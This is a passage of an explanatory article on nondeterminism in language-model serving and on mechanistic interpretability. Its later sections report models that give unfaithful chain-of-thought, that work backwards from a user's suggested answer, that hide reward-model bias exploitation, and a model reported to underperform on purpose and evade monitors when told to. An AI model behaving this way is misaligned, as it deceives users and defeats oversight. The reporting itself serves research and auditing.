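He's team then replaced the routines with batch-invariant ones, which add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 62% longer than the standard software.

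### Does the variation matter?

The number of problems a language model handles at once can change its final answers as well as its wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two models 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0, running eight at once, then 64, then all of them. The text of Qwen3-30B-A3B's solution changed on 790 problems, and its final answer changed on 33 (2.5%). Llama-3.1-70B's text changed on 484 problems and its final answer on 16.

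The changes mostly cancelled out, and Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, but they still matter to someone checking a particular answer. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a larger difference of up to nine percentage points for one model, though the number and generation of GPUs varied there as well as the batch size.

The problem also occurs at temperatures above 0. A fixed seed makes the software repeat the same random numbers, but a small change in the probabilities can make the same number select a different token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found the largest effects for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Image generators are affected too, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports no known fix that anyone has evaluated for them.

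Small numerical differences can also disrupt training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and a training program adjusts the model to make the better ones more likely. Common methods assume that the training program assigns each token the same probability as the software that generated it, but these are often separate programs that round differently. Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs. One left this mismatch uncorrected and collapsed partway through. The other two did not collapse: one had exactly matching probabilities, and the other corrected for the mismatch by reweighting the answers.

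### Batch size is not the only cause

Traffic cannot explain variation on a server that handles one request at a time. *Same Request, Different Answer* tested this case with agents working through 80 multi-step tasks at temperature 0. The experiment varied whether the server reused stored calculations for the part of a prompt it had already processed, as most servers do to save time.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that with reuse off, repeated runs matched in every token in all ten configurations. Turning reuse on changed the course of 36% to 91% of the tasks. Reuse changes how many tokens the server processes at once, which probably changes the order in which it adds numbers. llama.cpp, a program for running models, keeps a second store of past conversations by default. With one model, repeating the same work gave a different course on 31 of 80 tasks with this store on,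 and on one task with it off.

These results extend He's analysis more than they contradict it. His post already warned that the way a server splits up a single request must not affect the order of addition. But a developer who remembers only that "batch size causes the variation" would expect a private server with one user to give the same answer each time, and might be wrong.

### Making answers repeat

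Developers adopted He's remedy quickly. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode for the serving program SGLang that same month, and the rival program vLLM has an optional batch-invariant mode. DeepSeek built batch-invariant routines into both training and serving, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) claims that they reduce speed only slightly.

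Gond and colleagues measured larger slowdowns, with SGLang's deterministic mode reducing output by 24% to 36% across their tests. In one example with eleven simultaneous requests, the mode slowed all eleven even though only one needed a repeatable answer, and total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their alternative generates tokens with the fast routines, recalculates them in groups of fixed size, and discards any that do not match. It does this extra work only for requests that need repeatable answers.

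Xin and colleagues kept many of the fast routines but stopped the server from choosing between them based on the batch. When tuned for the expected traffic, their method took 4% to 17% longer per token than standard settings. The existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as standard settings.

A mode described as deterministic may still give varying results. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the raw scores from vLLM's and SGLang's deterministic modes bit by bit, each with two versions of one important routine. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma3-4B, all four had mismatches in every kind of test, including those that changed the batch size. Xin and colleagues had found both modes batch-invariant on the two models they used, so a developer cannot assume that a result for one model holds for another. A mismatch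 in the scores does not always change the words, and Qin and colleagues do not regard every mismatch as a bug.

### Three faults in Claude

Thinking Machines Lab traced variation in software that was working as designed. In the same month, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explained that three overlapping faults in the software around its model Claude had made the model's answers worse. Claude runs on three kinds of chips, from NVIDIA, Google and Amazon, and the faults affected them to different degrees.

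The first began on August 5, when the company's routing software mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the error more common. In the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users repeatedly got poor answers while others noticed nothing.

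The second fault came from a wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips. From August 25, it occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The third fault had a longer history. Claude normally chooses only among the most likely tokens, those whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 99%. The model is too large for one TPU, so the software must compare probabilities held on several chips. At temperature 0 it should choose the most probable token, but in December 2024 engineers noticed that it sometimes dropped that token, and they added a workaround.

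In August 2025 they traced this to a mismatch in precision. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the TPU's processor natively uses 32-bit ones. A setting called `xla_allow_excess_precision`, which is on by default, let the compiler convert some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable worked with differently rounded numbers.

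Two steps in a program can pick different tokens if they store probabilities with different precision. As a simplified example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4011 and 0.4013. A step that keeps four decimal places will pick the second, but one that keeps three gets 0.401 for both and may pick the first. If the program relies on both steps picking the same token, it can drop the more probable one.

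The extra precision caused an error here because only some steps used it. The compiler's settings allowed this, much as undefined behaviour allowed gcc to delete a safety check.

The engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and deployed it on August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both dates). Believing that they had fixed the root cause, they also removed the December workaround. This exposed a fault that the workaround had accidentally hidden in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most probable tokens. Its errors were supposed to affect only the least probable of these, where they hardly matter, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results.

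This was a compiler bug, and it was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that it affected Claude Haiku 3.5, and suspected that it affected some requests to two other models.

### Why the cause took weeks to find

Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and released them to small groups first. These tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A benchmark may also be too small to detect a rare fault. On a test of 500 questions, an error that affects 0.8% of requests would affect about four. Even if it spoiled all four answers, the score would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, which is less than the standard error of about 1.3 points for a model that normally gets 90% right.

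Users began reporting problems in early August, but at first Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Later the three faults produced different symptoms on different chips, which looked like random deterioration. When complaints rose sharply on August 29, nobody immediately connected the rise with that day's traffic change, because the change seemed routine. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

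The expected variation in answers probably made diagnosis even harder. If the same question can normally produce several answers, one bad answer does not show that a server is faulty. Gond and colleagues write that repeatable output helps engineers find bugs that appear only with certain batches. The top-k fault was such a bug. Repeatable output would not have made it obvious, but engineers could have compared the output of a suspect server with that of a working one, token by token.

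Anthropic corrected the routing and reversed the other two changes. It replaced approximate top-k with the exact version, which it had found was no longer prohibitively slow, and moved some other operations to 32 bits. It also added a check for unexpected characters, developed more sensitive evaluations, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. He noted that the published test for the compiler bug only printed its results. A unit test would be better at catching a fault in a single operation than a benchmark of whole answers, but it would have to cover the right batch sizes. The postmortem is Anthropic's own account,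 and outsiders cannot check its figures against the server logs.

### True causes that were not the whole cause

Both explanations were based on facts. GPUs do round numbers and run many threads at once, and Anthropic's code did mix 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic. Each explanation also fitted what people had seen, so they had little reason to look further. Engineers repeated the explanation about threads because answers did vary. Engineers at Anthropic acted on the belief that the mismatch fully explained the lost tokens when they removed the workaround.

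If the explanation about threads were right, repeating the same multiplication would give different results, and Horace He showed with a few lines of code that it doesn't. Anthropic's engineers could have run a similar check before removing the workaround, by comparing approximate top-k with the exact version at many batch sizes. Even that might have missed the fault, which could disappear when the surrounding operations changed or when someone turned on a debugging tool.

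## Do learned models compute what their developers think they compute?

Horace He could refute the usual explanation for varying answers because people had written the software around the language model, and he could run it and check. Nobody wrote the procedure inside the model, so its developers mostly have to guess how it reaches an answer. They often assume that a model solves a task the way a person would, and that any explanation it gives for its answer describes what it did. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to identify the computations a trained neural network performs, have tested both assumptions, starting with very small networks.

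### Addition on a clock face

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, because 9 plus 5 is 14, and 14 is the same as 2 on a 12-hour clock. This is called modular addition. A person adds the numbers and subtracts 12 if the total is more than 12. Neural networks can learn the task from examples, often with a prime number such as 59 in place of 12.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) analyzed a small transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, that had learned modular addition. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) describes the method they proposed, later named the "clock", which treats each number as an angle. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock, the method adds their angles clockwise from the top, 270 and 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The method needs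 no step for subtracting 12, because a full turn ends where it began.

The network stores an angle θ as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, so it cannot simply add angles. It would have to use a rule from trigonometry:

cos(θa + θb) = cos θa × cos θb − sin θa × sin θb

A similar rule gives the sine. The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency f. The number a is at the angle 360° × f × a ÷ n, where n is the number of hours on the clock. On a 12-hour clock with frequency 5, successive numbers are therefore 150 degrees apart.

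Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, changed the network's attention, the part that sets how much information to take from each position in the input. In their version it always took equal amounts from both numbers. They reported that these networks used a different method, the "pizza", which adds the positions on the circle instead of the angles:

(cos θa + cos θb, sin θa + sin θb)

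If you draw an arrow from the centre of the clock to each number and lay the two arrows end to end, they lead towards 7 for 9 and 5, halfway between them, and towards 1 for 3 and 11. Both pairs add up to 14, which is 2 on a clock, so the rest of the network has to output 2 for both of these opposite directions. Each answer therefore takes up two opposite slices of a disc.

Unlike the clock method, the pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour dial, the arrows to 4 and 10 cancel out, which leaves no direction from which to read the answer. With 59 hours, no two arrows cancel exactly, but numbers on nearly opposite sides give only a weak signal. The network can make up for this with its other circles, where the same two numbers may lie close together.

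Two works from 2025, with several authors in common, argue that nearly identical networks trained on the same data learn related methods. If the methods were unrelated, researchers would learn little about one network by understanding another. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that clock and pizza networks follow the same broad plan, in which each circle narrows down the possible answers and the circles together single out one.

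The plan resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it is 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, it must be 2, because the only other candidates are 6 and 10, which aren't in the first list. Since 59 is prime, it can't be divided into exact groups like these, and the networks use approximate ones. In one pizza network, neurons that responded strongly to a number also responded to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it.

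In the second work, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the networks in more detail. They plotted what reaches the first layer of neurons after attention in one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong's group had published. Both plots showed the pizza's disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in each. The supposed clock network also responded most strongly when its two numbers were close together, which Zhong's group had treated as the mark of a pizza network. Results were much the same in hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

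This is strong evidence against two separate methods, especially because it includes the original networks, but it doesn't quite prove that there is only one. The two designs still differed by a small but statistically significant amount, and the mathematical analysis uses a simple form for each neuron that the actual neurons only approximate. Another design, which receives the two numbers side by side, produced a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. The researchers count this as the same family because flattening the torus in a certain way gives the disc. Whether two networks "use the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how coarsely we describe them.

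A person would not do the sum by either the clock or the pizza method. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, specialists misdescribed the method a tiny network uses even though they could inspect every parameter, and the mistake went uncorrected for about two years.

### A carry that runs too far

A model's method matters because it affects which inputs the model gets wrong. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (Quirke and Barez, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer trained to add whole numbers. The transformer handled the digits in parallel, with different procedures for different positions, whereas people who add on paper work from right to left, passing each carry to the next column.

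This works for most sums, because a carry rarely passes through many columns. But in 77,778 + 22,222, the carry from the ones column passes through all the others and gives 100,000. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) cites this sum as one of the rare cases that the five-digit version got wrong.

Random testing would probably miss this failure. For a carry to run through all five columns, the last digits must add up to at least 10, as 45 of the 100 possible pairs do, and each of the other four pairs must add up to exactly 9, as 10 of the 100 do. The probability is 0.45 × 0.1^4, or about one in 22,000, so a test of 1,000 random sums has about a 96% chance of including none. A developer who assumed that the network added as people do would have no reason to look for such sums, but one who knew that it worked on the digits in parallel would try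 them first.

### Carrying the one

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text, and they can describe how they did a sum. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) compared these descriptions with the actual computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

A single neuron in such a model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement model to imitate the original using 30 million "features", which more often correspond to something recognisable. To find out what the arithmetic features did, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and recorded when each feature was active. They then traced which features led to a given answer.

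"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two paths that work in parallel when the model adds 36 and 59. One adds "something near 36" to "something near 60" and estimates a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits and looks them up in what amounts to a memorised table, where 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is correct, but it isn't the one they had traced. They also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found the same two paths. They attribute the mismatch to the model having learned the two skills separately. It learned to add through whatever changes to its parameters reduced its errors, and learned to explain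 addition by imitating explanations in its training text.

The tracing describes the replacement model, which only approximates Claude, so the researchers checked their findings by changing features in Claude itself. The feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" was also active when Claude completed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, Claude wrote 1998, as they expected.

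They also found Claude working backwards from a user's answer. The user asked for a calculation that required finding the cosine of 23,423 and multiplying it by 5, and mentioned having got 4 by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that multiplying by 5 gave 4. The tracing indicated that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's 4 by 5. Consistent with this, when the researchers varied the suggested answer, Claude's written steps always ended at whatever the user had suggested. In a similar problem with a square root that Claude could work out, it reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

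These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it covered only a small part of what the model did. In the cosine case, the researchers also had a good idea of what to look for. Still, the one false explanation in the arithmetic case is enough to show that a model's account of its method cannot be taken for granted.

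### What reasoning models leave out

Claude explained its answer to 36 + 59 after giving it, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. Reasoning models write a long "chain of thought" before answering. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can help produce the answer, but it may still omit factors that influenced the answer.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' chains of thought are faithful by asking multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. A hint might be a remark that the user favours answer C, or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. If the hint changed the model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention it. According to the summary in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Chains that left out the hint were longer on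 average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed chain is not necessarily complete. When further training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they exploited them more often but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models whose parameters anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 answers. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The kind of training predicted this share better than model size did.

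These percentages depend on how the texts are judged. In some chains the model writes that it is following the user's suggestion, while in others it mentions the suggestion but gives other reasons for the same answer. Young applied three classifiers to the same cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that appealed to the user's opinion, two of the classifiers agreed barely more often than chance. The gap between Chen's 25% and Young's higher figures may therefore reflect differences in judging as well as in the models.

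Some of the answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Young ran the models through an online service at temperature 0. Xin and colleagues found with maths problems that, even at this temperature, a final answer can change just because the server is handling a different number of requests. If that happened in a few of the 10,276 cases, it was correct to omit the hint from the chain of thought in those cases.

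Young also counted keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and then systematically suppress it. A more ordinary explanation is that final answers are usually short summaries that leave out most of the reasoning. A user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

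Artificial hints are a special case, and results vary greatly with the kind of hint. Young describes an experiment in which Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) used no hints and looked instead for contradictions, such as answering yes both when asked whether one thing is larger than another and when asked the reverse, with a different justification each time. At least one of those justifications cannot be the real reason for the answer. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones but were still not entirely faithful.

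### Reading the reasoning to catch misbehaviour

Companies use other programs to check a model's chain of thought for signs that the model is cheating or doing something its users did not ask for. Baker and colleagues, whom Young also cites, argue that this can work even if the text does not mirror the computation, as long as bad behaviour tends to leave some trace in it. Researchers call this property monitorability. It may hold better for long tasks than the hint tests suggest, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but may need to write out a complicated plan to carry it out.

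OpenAI has relied on such monitoring, and Gizmodo notes that several of its researchers put their names to a 2025 paper that called it valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra stated that the model was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the more detailed system card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

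According to OpenAI, Astra can control what it writes in its chain of thought better than Sol could, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without alerting the monitors, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

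OpenAI got most of these results by telling Astra to evade the monitors, so they show what the model can do when instructed, not what it usually does. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. But both findings come from the company that sells the model, and Astra's lower rate of violations is harder to establish if it can conceal its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

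Future model designs could make this more urgent. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing the next token. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models did most of their reasoning without writing any of it down. They did not necessarily blame looping for the drop in Astra's monitorability.

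### What a model can put into words

Some of what a model reports about itself is accurate, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) explains part of why. The paper examines several of Anthropic's Claude models for internal states that the models could put into words.

At each layer, a language model holds a long list of numbers, its internal state, for every token it has read. The researchers calculated the effect of a small change in this state on the model's output at that point and later in the text, and averaged the effects over 1,000 texts. This gave them a direction for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the state in the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to write "spider" at some point. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical term for a table of such effects. The J-space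 is the part of the internal state that a small number of these directions can account for.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active. When the researchers replaced it with the direction for "rugby", the model named rugby. They then split the model's representations of various concepts into the part inside the J-space, which made up only 6% to 7% of the variance, and the rest. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

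The J-space also holds intermediate steps that the model never writes down. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answers 8, and "spider" is active in the J-space before it does. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 such questions, replacing the intermediate step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

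For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, then 42, then 49 reached the top of the list in successive layers of Opus 4.5. A person would take the same steps in the same order, so the assumption that models work as people do is sometimes right. This doesn't conflict with what Lindsey and colleagues found, because a model can take the steps of a calculation in the usual order and still do each addition in an unusual way.

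Other experiments show that a model's reports can differ from its behaviour. The researchers gave Sonnet a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, Sonnet named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, Sonnet's answers almost always matched the substituted language when the question was about the language itself or something that depends on it, such as the word for "hello". The part of the model that answers such questions can therefore represent a different language from the one the model is writing in.

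Something similar may explain the false account of carrying the one, although nobody has tested that with this method. The model may be able to describe accurately what is in its J-space but have to make up the rest. The researchers found that much routine work, such as continuing a text or noticing a change of language, does not depend on the J-space. The J-space also never accounts for more than a tenth of the variance in the model's internal state, although the soccer experiment shows that variance is a poor measure of importance.

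Suppressing the most active J-space directions left Sonnet able to classify text and answer multiple-choice questions about facts, but made it much worse at questions that need several unwritten steps. Its performance on school maths problems fell far less if it could write out its reasoning. This gives some support to monitoring written reasoning, since the model evidently used the written steps to do work it would otherwise have had to do internally.

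Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that, if a model reasons with the same representations it uses for speaking, training what it says when asked would change what it does. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations without any interruption, although they had not trained that behaviour directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space undid most of the improvement.

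The Jacobian lens could help auditors when the chain of thought is not enough. Anthropic had trained one model to cater to known biases in a program that scores answers, and to hide this. One bias favoured poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the biases, and suppressing these features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. In a model trained in this way, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In both cases, however, the researchers knew what the model was hiding, which an auditor usually will not.

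The lens has other limits. Unless researchers extend it, it covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Exchanging number words worked poorly, either because the model handles small numbers elsewhere or because the lens does not detect them. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models, whose parameters outsiders cannot inspect. Others can apply the method to open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example.

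### Misreading the tools

Such methods help only if developers interpret the results correctly. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) describes interpretability as a match between a user's mental model of a system and what the system does. An accurate tool can still leave its user with the wrong mental model.

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular interpretability tools. One builds generalised additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input, so a user can view each contribution as a curve. The other, SHAP, divides each prediction of an existing model among the inputs.

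SHAP values are easy to misread. Suppose a model estimates the price of a flat at 200,000 euros with no information about it, 240,000 given only its size, 220,000 given only its location and 300,000 given both. SHAP averages the effect of each fact over the orders in which the facts could be added. Location adds 20,000 if it comes first and 60,000 if it comes second, so its share is 40,000. Size gets (40,000 + 80,000) ÷ 2, or 60,000, and the two shares add up to the 100,000 difference between the estimates with no information and with both facts. Adding the location doesn't change the estimate by 40,000 in either order, though a user might read the value that way. The value also doesn't show that moving the same flat elsewhere would change its price by 40,000.

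Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six practitioners about common problems in their work. They then watched 11 data scientists use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed another 197 people. According to a student's summary of the study (Jude 2020), the participants tended to trust the tools too much, and some misunderstood what the tools were for. Tools meant to correct their users could thus leave them more confident in a flawed model.

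Eleven people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and both tools have changed since 2020. The study also did not cover methods like the Jacobian lens, but there is reason to expect similar problems with them. The lens produces lists of ordinary words, and a reader who finds "panic" near the top of one can easily invent an explanation for what the model was doing. Gurnee and colleagues tested their explanations by swapping or removing a word and checking whether the output changed as they had predicted. SHAP users can do something similar by writing down what they expect a change to an input to do before they make it.

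## How can one tell whether an explanation of the inside is right?

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "soccer" with "rugby" inside a model, they could check whether its answer changed as they expected, but nobody has a correct account of the model to compare theirs with. To test a method in that stricter way, researchers have to try it on a system whose workings they already know.

### A processor studied like a brain

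Old processors are systems of this kind. The 6502 powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical version ran Atari's early game console. The Visual6502 team dissolved the casing of some of these chips in hot acid, photographed the circuits through a microscope, and worked out how the 3,510 transistors, the chip's tiny switches, are connected. The resulting simulation can run old video games, and an experimenter can read or change the state of any transistor in it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied standard methods from neuroscience to this simulation.

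"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes recordings of a simulated chip as it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. The researchers knew what a good explanation would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and carries it out with a few registers and an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

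Neuroscientists often infer what a part of the brain does from what an animal can no longer do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time, by fixing each in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. For another 200 it stopped two games, and for 186 only one. Disabling any one of the rest, about 45% of the total, stopped none of the games.

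A transistor is part of something like an adder, which any program can use. Someone who didn't know the chip might miss this and call some of the 186 "Donkey Kong transistors". A transistor may matter to only one of the three games because, for example, the other two don't need a certain operation before they show their first picture. A fourth game might need that operation too.

Another common method compares a neuron's activity with something in the animal's surroundings. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen. A few transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, but they knew that the five they present have no direct connection with it. They suspect that brightness and the processor's work vary together because both change from one stage of a game to the next.

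They then looked at correlations among 64 transistors. Most pairs were barely correlated, yet a model that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how many would switch on together. Recordings of neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often hope to learn from it how neurons interact. On the chip, the pattern did nothing to help identify adders or registers.

To find out which parts of the chip influence which, the researchers tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. Some of the results were right, such as the registers' effect on the accumulator, where the processor keeps the results of arithmetic. But the analysis of Pitfall missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

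The last analysis, dimensionality reduction, used all the transistors at once. It looks for a few underlying signals that, added together in different amounts, roughly reproduce every transistor's activity. Jonas and Kording extracted six and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One matched the chip's clock, another matched the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the switching between reading and writing memory.

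These matches are correct but explain little about how the processor decodes an instruction or adds two numbers. The method can only add signals together, so it misses effects that depend on combinations of transistors, and it cannot represent parts made of smaller parts. The researchers also recognised the clock from a list of the chip's signals, and nobody has such a list for a brain. They set the number of signals to six by hand because that gave the most interpretable results, and they say the matches they show are particularly interpretable.

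### Is a chip a fair test?

Jonas and Kording call their own use of the methods naive, and running three games is a crude way to study a processor. They could have written a program that only adds, and they think disabling transistors would then have told them more. They kept to games because neuroscientists cannot make an animal use only one kind of computation. So the experiment is a warning about applying these methods to complicated behaviour, but it doesn't show that the methods would fail in every experiment on a chip.

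In the blog post *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, a neuroscientist objects to comparing brains and trained networks with computers. A computer's layers are separate because engineers designed them that way. The same transistors run Donkey Kong and Pitfall, and the games differ in their programs, so searching for a game among the transistors is bound to disappoint. Nobody separated a brain into such layers, and training adjusts all the parameters of a neural network together. The blogger therefore thinks that the parts of brains and trained networks correspond more closely to things in the world than transistors do, and cites neurons that respond to a particular actress and the millions of interpretable features that researchers have found in language models.

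The blogger offers this only as a guess, but it is a plausible reason why the methods find more in a network than on a chip. It does not show that the findings are right. The analyses of the 6502 also produced many patterns, and someone without the circuit diagram could not have known that the clock signal was part of how the chip works and the supposed tuning to brightness was not.

Access to the inside isn't enough to show that an explanation is right, either. Researchers can read and change every value in a neural network, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain, but Jonas and Kording had the same access to their simulated chip. Control over the input is more useful. When Lindsey and colleagues ran their 10,000 sums through Claude, it was close to having a processor run a program that only adds. But they had no circuit diagram to check their findings against, so they needed another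 way to catch false ones.

### Findings where there is nothing to find

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge the people's emotions. A standard analysis of the time found places in its brain where activity seemed to predict the emotional situations. The scanner divides a brain into many small volumes, and the researchers had tested each one without correcting for the number of tests, so some could pass by chance.

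The same thing can happen with a neural network. Suppose that researchers test 10,000 features for a connection with sarcasm, and count a feature as connected if chance alone would produce such a strong result only 1% of the time. If none of the features has anything to do with sarcasm, they should still expect

10,000 × 0.01 = 100 hits.

A few of 100 hits will probably make good illustrations. The same threshold would give about 300,000 hits among the 30 million features in Lindsey and colleagues' replacement model.

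The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, a result would then count only if chance would produce one as strong at most once in a million tries, and the risk of even one false hit would be at most 1%. But weak, real connections will often fail such a strict test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a problem of this kind, and that correcting for the number of tests removes only the easiest part of it. In the first example, the researchers replaced the trained parameters of BERT, a widely used language model, with random ones. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the randomized model and found many internal values that correlated weakly with whether the review was positive. They did not expect these correlations to survive a correction for the number of tests.

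They also trained a probe, a simple program that learns to predict some property of a text from a network's internal values. The probe could to some extent tell positive from negative reviews, even for sentences it had not trained on. It could do this because a network with random parameters still turns different words into different numbers. "Awful" and "wonderful" therefore produce different internal values, and the probe can learn which values go with which verdict. The probe had learned something about film reviews even though the network had learned nothing.

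Adebayo and colleagues reported an earlier form of this check in 2018. They studied saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most for a network's answer. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, such maps could still look plausible after they randomised the network's parameters. A map that mostly traces the outline of a dog will look sensible whatever the network has learned. Later work found that sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting features from language models, also turned up apparently interpretable features in random networks.

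### Random networks as a control

A researcher can guard against this by applying the same method to a number of random networks and asking whether the trained network gives a better result. If k of B random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value, which measures how easily the random networks could have matched it, is

p = (1 + k) ÷ (B + 1).

With 20 random networks and none as good as the trained one, p is 1/21, or about 4.8%. With 100 it is about 1%.

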